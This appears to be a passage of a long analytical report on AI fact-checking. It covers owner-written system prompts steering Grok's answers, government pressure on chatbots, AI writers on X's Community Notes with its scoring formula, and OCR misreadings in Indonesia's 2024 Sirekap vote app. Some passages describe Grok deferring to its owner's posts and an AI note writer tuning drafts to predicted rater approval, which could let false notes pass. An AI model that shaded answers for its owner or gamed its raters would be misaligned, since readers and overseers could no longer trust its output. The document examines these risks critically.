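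A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern Musk often raises.

The New York Times tested whether such changes had a wider effect. Its reporters ran Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times and asked 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, particularly on government and the economy, and the answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).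 A version for businesses that lacked the public bot's instructions was more neutral, according to The Decoder.

A few sentences of instructions can shift a model's answers on many subjects, but the person who writes them doesn't fully control which way the answers shift. The Times asked about political opinions, so its test didn't measure how many factual verdicts changed.

### Which changes outsiders could detect

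Outsiders found these changes in different ways, and the easiest to find were not necessarily the most important. techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* recounts that the prompts xAI published in May 2025 told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". Reporters found that, among the major AI companies they checked, only xAI and Anthropic had made their prompts public. The July instruction about media bias became news because people could see it.

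Publishing Grok's prompts is useful only if they match the prompts in use. After Grok produced antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI partly blamed an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison found that this line was missing from the public history of Grok's prompts. xAI copied its prompts to the public site by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish every new version automatically. Even then, readers would have to trust xAI's copying software, because nobody outside the company can compare the published prompt with the one on its servers.

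Users discovered another source of influence by watching what Grok searched for. AINews' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that the model looked up Musk's posts before answering some political questions, although nobody had asked for his view. A hidden instruction or something learned in training might have caused this. A later version of the published prompt removed the behaviour.

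The May incident was easy to notice because the instruction affected Grok's answers to questions about baseball. If it had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have noticed, and xAI might not have had to explain it.

A random sample of fact-checks is a poor way to find such narrow changes. If a new instruction altered one answer in 500, a random sample of 188 posts, the number the fact-checkers rated for Renault and colleagues, would have about a 69% chance of containing no affected answer. Asking Grok the same sensitive questions every week, including questions about the owner and his rivals, would be more likely to reveal the change. This would also work for changes made in training, which do not appear in the prompt.

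The choice of search results can matter as much as the instructions. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in American elections and told them not to hedge. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), the researchers asked about 479 races three times each. When the models chose a major-party candidate, Grok picked the Republican in 952 of 1,038 answers (92%), and GPT picked the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%). Both also refused to answer hundreds of times.

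Grok's searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). In a smaller test without web access, Grok refused in 27 of 30 cases. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that the researchers noticed some Grok requests contained extra instructions, which they could not read.

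The study used the developer interface, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. Recommending a candidate is also a different task from checking a fact. Still, a company could change which sites its search tool favours without changing the published prompt. But GPT's choices were even more one-sided than Grok's, and one-sided answers can also come from training data or search results, so they are weak evidence that an owner has interfered.

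### Pressure from governments

In 2024, officials from five American states got X to change Grok's election answers by complaining about errors. Governments also have stronger means of influence, which they can use to protect their own claims as well as to correct mistakes.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* quotes its requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy, not to what a chatbot tells the public. It sets two conditions, which it calls truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

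The order left the details to the White House budget office, which issued its rules in December 2025. Agencies had to write the two conditions into their contracts for language models. They also had to obtain basic documentation from the vendor and a way for users to report output that breaks the conditions. If a vendor fails to comply and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

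Supporters can point out that the order encourages disclosure, since a vendor may show its compliance by revealing its system prompt or test results. Similar openness helped outsiders find some of the changes to Grok. But administration officials judge what counts as neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it forbids. An administration therefore has financial leverage over companies whose products people use to check its statements.

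A company could comply by writing a separate prompt for government customers, which would leave everyone else's answers unchanged. If it instead changed the training of a shared model, every user would be affected, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had corrected a bias or given in to a customer.

Other governments restrict AI output directly. China's rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked access to some Grok replies that prosecutors said insulted President Erdoğan. People knew about the Turkish order and could argue over it, but when a requirement shapes a model before release, there is no blocked reply to point to.

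### Verdicts against the owner's side

Musk campaigned for Trump in 2024, but Grok's fact-checks did not favor his political allies the following year. Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Earlier research had found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters. In March 2026, Mantzarlis found that Grok still relied on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged.

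Tests of political opinions have produced similar results. Americans who rated the answers of major models available in late summer 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. When the Washington Post tested newer chatbots in 2026, Grok still gave exclusively left-leaning arguments more often than exclusively right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from much the same data as its rivals, or even from their output. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing network Gab built on what it calls conservative principles, also leaned left.

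A test in August 2026 had a different result. Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, reports that the test used 100 factual questions, each designed to draw out a falsehood popular on the left or the right. Grok was the only chatbot to repeat more falsehoods from the right than from the left. Results in such tests depend heavily on the choice of questions. The Washington Post's questions were about arguments, not facts, so Grok could lean left in that test and right in this one.

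Evidence about averages also can't rule out capture. An owner may not care how a model answers thousands of routine questions if it protects him on the few that concern him personally. The February 2025 instruction, for example, covered only claims about two men, so Grok could have followed it and still ruled against Republican accounts as often as before.

Rival bots offer better protection because a user who distrusts Grok can tag Perplexity under the same post. But users appear to choose between them partly by political party. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties most often asked about posts by Republicans.

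Renault and colleagues also tested whether the answers change minds, in an experiment on 1,592 Americans. Reading a bot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. However, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, everyone who requests a fact-check from Grok knows its source, because they have to type its name.

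## AI-written Community Notes

To avoid this kind of partisan distrust, Community Notes displays a note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. In September 2025, X began admitting AI programs as writers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a single program from SpaceXAI wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed. Human volunteers still rate the notes, so the system's reliability depends heavily on which errors they can catch.

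### How X scores a note

Contributors rate each proposed note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, explain how the algorithm turns these ratings into a score. It arranges them in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Most cells are empty because nobody rates more than a small share of the notes. A method called matrix factorisation then finds the numbers for each rater and note that best reproduce the filled cells. It predicts rater u's rating of note n as

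r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

where:

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful;
- iᵤ is how lenient this rater is;
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, whose product is positive when they match;
- iₙ is the helpfulness that remains after allowing for everything else.

The algorithm infers users' viewpoints from their past ratings, without any data on their politics. In practice, these viewpoints largely follow the divide between left and right. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X displays a note if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks.

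Suppose two notes each get 20 ratings, 16 "helpful" and 4 "not helpful". Every rater has a baseline μ + iᵤ of 0.2 and a viewpoint of either −0.8 (left) or +0.8 (right).

- **A partisan note.** All 16 raters on the left find it helpful, and all 4 on the right do not. The equation fits these ratings exactly if iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = −0.625, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the right.
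- **A note with broad support.** Eight of ten raters on each side find it helpful. Both sides give it an average of 0.8, so fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.6.

Both notes have 80% approval, but the partisan one fails both thresholds.

The real algorithm also pulls the score towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the effect is like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. If r̄ is the note's average helpfulness before this adjustment and k is the number of ratings, then

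iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97).

The note with broad support therefore scores 0.6 × 20 / 28.97, or 0.41, and X displays it. With the same average after only ten ratings, it would have scored 0.32 and X would not yet have displayed it. Mildly favourable ratings can cause X to stop displaying a note. Five more ratings of "somewhat helpful", each worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, would lower this note's score to just under 0.40.

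Many notes aren't displayed because too few people have rated them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undisplayed notes that had failed only on the helpfulness score. About a third already had a high enough average and needed only more ratings.

X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, so outsiders can recompute the scores, which they cannot do with the shared terrorism database. Meta adopted the same algorithm when it ended its American fact-checking programme, but Meta does not give researchers access to its data, as Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*.

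### How AI writers take part

An AI writer receives lists of posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking something like "@grok is this true?" It proposes notes through a programming interface, and X labels them for raters as AI-generated.

Each new writer has to pass a test on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for abusive content. Another model checks whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. Once a writer passes, its daily limit depends on its record. X subtracts the number of notes that raters rejected from the number it displayed and divides the difference by the total. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

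SpaceXAI's program, the Community Writer, uses the same interface and limits as everyone else's programs. Two versions of Grok, one of them trained further on what raters found helpful in the past, research each post and draft notes. Other models then filter the drafts, partly by predicting whether raters will approve. The program tracks each posted note's ratings and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes but used only 22% of contributors' ratings.

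### Li and Bakker's field study

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence about each post, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and drafted it. The program skipped 29.0% of posts because they did not seem misleading and 6.9% because it had too little evidence. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the AI and human notes a total of 108,169 ratings.

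On average, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all found a larger share of the AI notes helpful than of the human notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 among left-leaning and centrist raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The advantage also shrank towards both extremes, and the fitted equation implies that strongly right-leaning raters preferred the human notes.

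The advantage of AI notes looks small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of these comparisons, the person gave both notes the same rating. They rated the AI note higher in 15.8% and the human note higher in 13.2%.

Yet X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this gap. AI writers could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with an average helpfulness of 0.5 would score about 0.43 after 51 ratings but 0.36 after 22, so X would display it only in the first case.

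To reduce this problem, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. X would have displayed 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes, but so few ratings remained that this difference could be due to chance. The method also can't show which note people read first, and the first may have affected how they judged the second.

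*AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, compared notes across all posts and found the opposite of the raw display rates in the field study. X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. But AI writers worked from posts that users had already flagged, while people could also write notes on obscure posts that few others would rate.

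Raters in Li and Bakker's study seem to have preferred AI notes for their better sourcing and more neutral tone. They praised the AI notes' sources more often and called the notes argumentative or biased less often. There was no sign that they noticed fewer factual errors in AI notes. Among ratings that allowed criticism, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). They were also more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

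The AI notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker's program had no specialised detector and could not read Google's watermark. R Street Institute found that AI writers labelled 39.4% of their notes as concerning manipulated media, compared with 13.3% for people. The institute suggests that AI has a natural advantage at spotting such media, but the field study gives little support for that. The higher share may simply mean that AI writers make this accusation more often.

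### What the ratings can catch

Raters have stopped some obvious mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes two AI notes that X did not display. One claimed that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was serving his second term, and the other called him a private citizen.

The viewpoint term in the equation should also stop notes that appeal to only one side, but it works less well in some conditions. Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those the algorithm published were unhelpful, even though every rater was honest. The algorithm also held back more than 40% of the helpful notes in each of their main simulations with honest raters.

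Dishonest raters could do more damage. When about 12% of the simulated raters marked down every helpful note, the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes. X has since added a second scoring model, so these exact figures may not apply today. But people do try to suppress notes. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark down a note that X was displaying. About a day later, the note had lost its "helpful" status. Deleting AI notes after a few poor ratings saves volunteers' time, but it could make such campaigns easier, because a small group might get a note deleted before many others see it.

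Ratings offer less protection against an error that people on both sides find plausible, because the equation measures agreement among raters and has no separate term for truth. Agreement has been a good guide to accuracy on at least one subject. In a 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues, Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. The study predates AI writers on Community Notes, some of which now select their notes by predicting what raters will approve.

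A filter that predicts raters' judgments saves work but does not provide a second check on the facts. Suppose a program drafts 1,000 notes, of which 50 are false, and raters would recognise 30 of the false notes and accept the other 20. A filter that predicts the raters perfectly would remove the 30, so the raters' rejection rate would fall and the program would look more accurate. But the raters would still accept the other 20, and readers would see as many false notes as before. The Community Writer does have at least one filter that checks evidence directly, by comparing screenshots of a post's pictures with screenshots of the note's sources.

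Several writers can also repeat the same error. The Community Writer and Li and Bakker's program both used Grok for research, so one bad search result could lead to the same mistake in both writers' notes. On some posts, the Community Writer submits a note from each of its two versions of Grok. Raters who see that the notes agree may think two writers have confirmed the claim independently. People use Grok too, and 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample linked to it. Grok also cites Community Notes in its answers, so it could use its own mistake as a source.

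A note can do harm even if raters never approve it. An AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote the proposed note that led Grok to misdate MSNBC's new protest footage to 2017. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted 1,143 notes from this account in about eleven weeks, more than from any other contributor. Contributors could see the proposed note, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. The account eventually corrected itself.

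Raters can only judge notes that someone has written, so they would have nothing to reject if an AI writer avoided posts by its owner or his allies. There is no evidence that the Community Writer does this. SpaceXAI has published the program's code and prompts, but these would not reveal a bias that the specially trained version of Grok had learned. Outsiders could test for such a bias by comparing how often the program writes notes on Musk's posts with how often it does so on similar posts that users flagged equally often. Human writers also provide some protection because they can write about any post. In June, 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no proposed note from an AI.

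### Are people leaving?

AI's share of Community Notes grew quickly, although researchers have measured it in different ways.

| Period | AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.2% of proposed notes | R Street Institute |
| Autumn 2025 | 5–10% of displayed notes a day, from eight accounts | Columbia Journalism Review |
| March 2026 | 12.7% of proposed notes | R Street Institute |
| Early to mid-May 2026 | 50.3% of displayed notes, from eight accounts | Indicator |
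| June 2026 | 41% of proposed and 52% of displayed notes, from the Community Writer alone | Miller and colleagues |

There are fewer independent writers than accounts. Miller and colleagues count 19 active AI accounts, but the Community Writer uses several of them. If SpaceXAI switched off the Community Writer or introduced a fault in it, about half of the displayed notes could disappear or be affected.

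Human writers were already quitting sooner before AI began writing notes. Truong and colleagues report that the share still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. Contributors are less likely to continue if X never displays their notes. But R Street Institute found no clear decline in the number of human notes after AI began contributing. People wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 a month from September 2025 to March 2026.

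It is less clear whether AI notes added to human notes or replaced them after March. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human work, and the number of notes X displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. They also found that no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with a displayed note. AI may be covering posts that people would have ignored, or people may stop writing notes when an AI writes one first.

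Their figures suggest that AI notes have replaced at least some human ones. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of displayed notes in September 2026, all the other writers together produced about 0.89 times as many as a year earlier (0.48 × 1.86). The number of displayed human notes would then have fallen by at least 11%. This doesn't show that people have left, since they may be writing as much as before but losing the competition for ratings.

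X has also tried a system in which people edit AI drafts. In Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and others rate it and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions written up to 5 May. The suggestions generally improved the notes, but only 1.8% of the versions achieved "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes.

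Again, the main problem was a lack of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters, while the median human note had 23. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. In 4.8% of suggestions, contributors objected to the use of AI. About 83% of the raters had already earned the right to write notes, so the new system relied mostly on experienced contributors.

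## Indonesia's tally-reading app in the 2024 election

In Indonesia's general election of 14 February 2024, an app called Sirekap read handwritten vote totals from photographs. Unlike X, which displays an AI-written note only after people have rated it, the General Elections Commission (KPU) put the readings on a public website before people had checked them. It corrected them later. The official result came five weeks after the vote, from a separate paper-based tally.

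### Two routes from one form

Staff at more than 820,000 polling stations counted the ballots by hand and wrote each candidate's total on a large paper form. For the official tally, officials added up the results at sub-district, regency or city, provincial and national level, while witnesses for the candidates and parties watched. For the website, polling staff photographed the form with a registered phone, and Sirekap read the digits using optical character recognition, which turns pictures of writing into text. The website showed the photograph, the numbers Sirekap had read and running national totals.

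The two routes overlapped because officials also used Sirekap as a working tool for the official tally. But if its figures differed from the sub-district's paper form, KPU's rules required officials to correct Sirekap, so the official result was software independent as long as they followed that rule.

KPU had good reasons to want such an app. In 2019, officials typed the figures into an older system, and monitors found at least 680 faults in it within about a week, including 196 data-entry errors, according to The Jakarta Post's *No indication of systematic cheating in vote recap* (2019). Jaring.id's *Does the elections tabulation application really work?* reports that 5,175 election workers had fallen ill on duty, most of them exhausted by filling in forms. In the same article, published before Sirekap's first use in the 2020 regional elections, a KPU commissioner said the app's character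 recognition still needed work.

### How 39 votes became 839

At polling station 901 in Hutuo, in the province of Gorontalo, the form recorded 6 votes for Anies Baswedan, 39 for Prabowo Subianto and 1 for Ganjar Pranowo. Sirekap read the two smaller numbers correctly but read Prabowo's 39 as 839. On the afternoon of 15 February, the website showed the wrong figure, and his national total included 800 votes that nobody had cast. KPU later corrected both numbers.

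The ethics council for election officials (DKPP, 2024) examined this station and five others that a complainant had listed. The table shows four of the six, plus a station in Cianjur from *KPU admits Sirekap app inaccurately reads vote data* (Reliubun, 2024).

| Polling station | Candidate | Paper form | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutuo, Gorontalo | Prabowo | 39 | 839 |
| Bantur, East Java | Prabowo | 136 | 136,188 |
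| Pulo Gebang, Jakarta | Prabowo | 74 | 748 |
| | Ganjar | 16 | 160 |
| Banda Masen, Aceh | Anies | 173 | 73 |
| Cianjur, West Java | Anies | 112 | 222 |

The election supervisory agency, Bawaslu, had its own observers' figures for the complainant's six stations, and they matched the paper every time.

An average station had about 200 valid presidential votes, so the website credited one station in Bantur with as many votes as nearly 700 average stations. Software that rejected any total above the number of registered voters would have prevented that error and the one in Hutuo, but not the one in Banda Masen, where 73 was a plausible number.

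Volunteers from the monitoring group JagaSuara found mismatches at about 19,000 stations, and the errors had inflated every candidate's total, according to Rumah Pemilu's *JagaSuara 2024 Finds Sirekap Counting Errors in 19 Thousand TPS* (2024). Rumah Pemilu also reports that JagaSuara found no pattern favouring anyone and attributed most cases to technical mistakes. The complainant's selection of six stations had looked like evidence of a plot because Prabowo gained votes at five of them and Anies gained none at any.

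### How many stations, and why

KPU first counted 2,325 stations with misread presidential results. On 19 February it said 1,223 were still wrong (VOI, 2024). APSN (2024) puts that at 0.2% of the 586,646 stations that had reported by then. Eight days later, KPU's chair said the commission had corrected the presidential figures for 154,541 stations, about 19% of all stations, according to VOI.

The early counts were probably so low because they covered only the errors that Sirekap itself had flagged. KPU told the ethics council that it had no way of knowing about misreadings the system failed to detect. JagaSuara's findings fit this explanation. KPU had corrected 3,075 of the stations on JagaSuara's list, mostly those with extreme errors, and left 16,095 uncorrected.

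Marsudi Wahyu Kisworo, a computing professor who testified for KPU, gave a much higher error rate. He told the Constitutional Court that the character recognition was nominally 99% accurate but at most 93% accurate in practice, according to MKRI's *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues* (2024), a report by the court's news service. If each of the three candidates' totals had an independent 7% chance of being wrong, about 20% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.93³). That is close to the share of stations KPU said it had corrected, although the match may be a coincidence.

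Marsudi blamed varied handwriting, poor phone cameras and folded paper. KPU commissioner Idham Holik gave the examples of a 3 read as an 8 and a 2 read as a 7 (Antara, *KPU klaim salah input Sirekap karena kesalahan manusia dan sistem*). The forms had instructions to write digits in the style of a digital clock, but Sirekap often misread the digits even when staff followed them. The certificates that KPU showed the ethics council covered information security, which has little to do with how accurately Sirekap read digits.

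The software also made the paper a slightly worse record. Staff would normally correct a form by crossing out the wrong number, writing the right one and initialling the change. Sirekap could not read crossed-out entries, so KPU had staff cover mistakes on the large form with correction fluid. This hid the old number, which crossing out would have left visible to anyone who later checked the form.

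### Slow corrections

Polling staff were best placed to correct a misreading because they had just filled in the form. KPU let them edit the app's readings for the legislative elections but not for the presidential one, saying that it wanted to preserve the original figures. Only KPU's regency and city offices could change the presidential readings. KPU also assigned 500 employees, working in three shifts, to correct errors by hand.

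The restriction was meant to prevent tampering, but it made honest corrections look more suspicious, because a wrong figure could stay public for days until someone in a distant office changed it. The ethics council ruled that KPU should have let polling staff edit the figures for every race, because treating the presidential race differently could make people suspect unfairness.

On 13 February, the day before the vote, Bawaslu asked KPU about public reports that Sirekap's readings did not match the photographs and that nobody could correct the readings. On 17 February, Bawaslu advised KPU to keep publishing the photographs but hide the vote totals until Sirekap could read the forms accurately.

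### Why the charts disappeared

KPU kept the totals online for more than two weeks after that advice. Its chair, Hasyim Asy'ari, defended the display in Antara's *KPU tayangan Sirekap tidak akan dihentikan* as a matter of transparency.

Then a small party, PSI, rose sharply in the legislative count. Kompas' *PPP votes down, PSI up, KPU* (2024) reports that PSI gained 19,000 votes from 110 stations in two hours, or about 173 at each. That would be most of the votes at a typical station, though PSI had only about 3% nationally. Over the same days, the total for a rival party, PPP, fell from 3,058,013 to 3,037,798, even though voters cannot withdraw votes they have cast. On 4 March, Idham blamed character recognition for PSI's rise (Republika, 2024).

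KPU removed the charts and totals the next day and left only the photographs. Idham said that KPU's policy was now to show only authentic evidence of the vote, according to Antara's *Bawaslu RI sebut tabulasi hilang di Sirekap menandakan permasalahan* (2024). Bawaslu criticised the removal, although it had recommended roughly the same step in February. People might have seen a pause on the third day as a repair, but by March many were already watching for fraud.

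Experts warned that the gap could feed speculation about the official tally, which only representatives of candidates and parties could attend (The Jakarta Post, *Presidential campaign teams allege foul play in Sirekap tech chaos*, 2024). Indonesia Corruption Watch argued that KPU should have left the discrepancies visible because they helped the public monitor the result (Rumah Pemilu, *ICW Condemns Closing of KPU Sirekap Graphic*, 2024).

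### The case in the Constitutional Court

Prabowo won with 58.59% of the official vote, and both losing pairs asked the court to annul the result. Ganjar and his running mate, Mahfud MD, made six groups of arguments, one of which concerned Sirekap. Others concerned the candidacy of Prabowo's running mate, Gibran Rakabuming Raka, a son of then president Joko Widodo, and the government's distribution of social aid before the vote.

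Ganjar and Mahfud's main witness on the app was Hairul Anas Suaidi, who had built a program to copy the forms and figures from KPU's website and keep the old versions. According to MKRI's *Ganjar-Mahfud Witnesses Reveal Vote Inflation on Sirekap* (2024), he testified that his checks had found discrepancies of 23 to 28 million votes while the candidates' shares stayed fairly stable. He suspected that someone had turned invalid votes into valid ones. His archive was useful evidence that the website's figures were unreliable, but the stable shares are weak evidence of fraud, because shares normally settle once most stations have reported.

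Marsudi replied that only the paper-based tally had legal force, so the result would have been the same without Sirekap. He conceded that in future someone should verify the readings before KPU publishes them.

On 22 April 2024, the court rejected both petitions. According to MKRI's *Court Rejects Ganjar-Mahfud's Allegation of Presidential Election Violations* (2024), the court agreed that Sirekap's data had been inaccurate and had caused public uproar, but found that KPU had based the official result on the manual tally. Three of the eight justices dissented over social aid and the neutrality of officials, not over Sirekap. Justice Enny Nurbaningsih, for example, wanted a new vote in some regions because of evidence that officials there had taken sides.

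In May, the court went further in a dispute over a legislative seat in Aceh and held that it had no jurisdiction over Sirekap's results (MKRI, *Court Lacks Jurisdiction over Sirekap Results*, 2024). The ruling follows from the law, since the app's figures were never an election result. It also means a candidate harmed by a false public total could not ask this court to correct it.

### The result and the trust in it

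The misreadings could change the official result only if officials copied them into the paper tally, where witnesses could object. But KPU paused the tally in some sub-districts to match Sirekap's data to the forms (Fauziyah and Bhwana, *KPU Says Sirekap Temporary Suspension Aims to Synchronize Data*, 2024). Marsudi's claim that the app had no effect is therefore true of the vote totals, but the app did delay the count there.

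Around the time KPU removed the charts, Sirekap showed Prabowo at 58.82% with 78.10% of stations processed, according to APSN. This was 0.23 percentage points above his official share. This small gap suggests that the remaining errors did not systematically favour him by much. It can't show that the forms were filled in honestly, because both totals came from the same forms.

VOI reported that Mahfud wanted a forensic audit of Sirekap but accepted that it would not change the result, which was based on the manual count.

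The damage to trust is harder to measure. The ethics council and the court both found that the errors had caused an uproar, and the losing campaigns cited the errors as evidence of fraud. But those campaigns had several other grievances, and Marsudi noted that digital vote counts had been contentious in Indonesia since 2004. There would still have been a dispute without Sirekap, though the campaigns would probably have had fewer striking screenshots to point to.

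One interpretation is that openness worked. The website showed each photograph beside the app's reading, so anyone could spot an error without special access, and people did so within a day. Faults in a closed system might have stayed hidden. The opposite interpretation is that KPU created the suspicion by publishing totals it knew it would have to change. DKPP's *Salinan Putusan Perkara 43 44 Tahun 2024 Bawaslu RI* (2024) describes one complaint about a drop in Anies's total on the evening of 15 February. Someone who saw only the total could not tell whether such a drop was a correction or a theft.

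Both interpretations can be right, because the first is about the photographs and the second is about the totals. KPU could have published every photograph immediately and added a station's votes to the totals only after a person had checked the app's reading. If the 500 employees had split all the presidential forms and spent a minute on each, they would have needed about 27 hours apiece, or less than four working days. When a figure changed later, the website could have kept the old one beside the new one and given the reason for the change. Hairul had to build his own record of the changes, and he took it as evidence of fraud.

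### After the election

In August 2024, the ethics council gave six commissioners a formal warning for failing to ensure that the published figures were accurate. It did not sanction Hasyim, whom the president had dismissed in July after a separate ethics case.

The Constitutional Court had recommended that a competent, independent institution audit Sirekap before KPU used it again. It also suggested that a body independent of the election organisers might run the app. An outside operator would make it harder for KPU to shape the public figures, but its software would still misread handwriting if nobody checked it.

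Neither ruling ordered a particular redesign, and it is unclear how much KPU changed before the regional elections that November. Rumah Pemilu's *Sirekap's Evaluation and Recommendations for the 2024 Regional Elections* notes that KPU had already struggled to verify Sirekap's data in the 2020 regional elections.

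## Georgia's software audit of every ballot image

Georgia, like Indonesia, uses software to read text from images of election documents, but Georgia uses it to check a count that officials already have. The voting system's scanners produce the official result, and Enhanced Voting's software then does its own count from the scanners' ballot images. If the software misreads a ballot, a county employee spends a few minutes reviewing it, whereas in Indonesia a misreading could put a false total on a public website. It is less clear how much the second count adds, because both counts depend on the same scanners.

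### One ballot, read twice

A voter at a Georgia polling place chooses candidates on a touchscreen and takes the printed sheet to a scanner. Wilson and colleagues, in their July 2026 report, describe what happens next:

1. The scanner reads the QR code and writes a cast vote record, its electronic record of the votes on that ballot.
2. It also saves a black-and-white image of the sheet and attaches a readable copy of the record to the image.
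3. The county adds up the cast vote records to get the official totals.
4. County staff upload the images, records and totals to Enhanced Voting.
5. Enhanced Voting's software reads the name of the ballot style to find out which contests should be on the sheet. It then reads each contest title and the choice printed under it, and ignores the QR code.
6. The software compares each reading with that ballot's cast vote record, and its own totals with the official ones.
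7. County staff look at every image that the software can't read confidently or that disagrees with the record.

Voters had marked about 2% of the May 2026 ballots by hand, and on those the software looks for filled ovals instead of text.

Checking each ballot can reveal errors that don't show up in the totals. If a scanner recorded one vote for Smith as a vote for Jones, and one vote for Jones as a vote for Smith, both totals would still be right.

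### What the 159 discrepancies were

The May audit changed no outcome, but on 159 ballots its reading differed from the original record, for four different reasons:

| Cause | Ballots | Was the original count wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| People judged hand-marked votes differently | 74 | Sometimes |
| Counties exported images and records at different times | 69 | No |
| Touchscreen and scanner used different ballot definitions | 13 | Yes |
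| Scanner recorded another ballot's votes | 3 | Yes |

The 69 export problems were mistakes in the audit's data. Staff in five counties had rescanned ballots or exported the two sets of files at different times, so the software compared one ballot's image with another ballot's record.

Some of the 74 differences over hand-marked votes were plain errors in the original count. On 13 ballots in Muscogee County, staff had assigned votes to a candidate the voter had clearly not chosen. On another eight ballots in the county, the voting system had missed faint marks.

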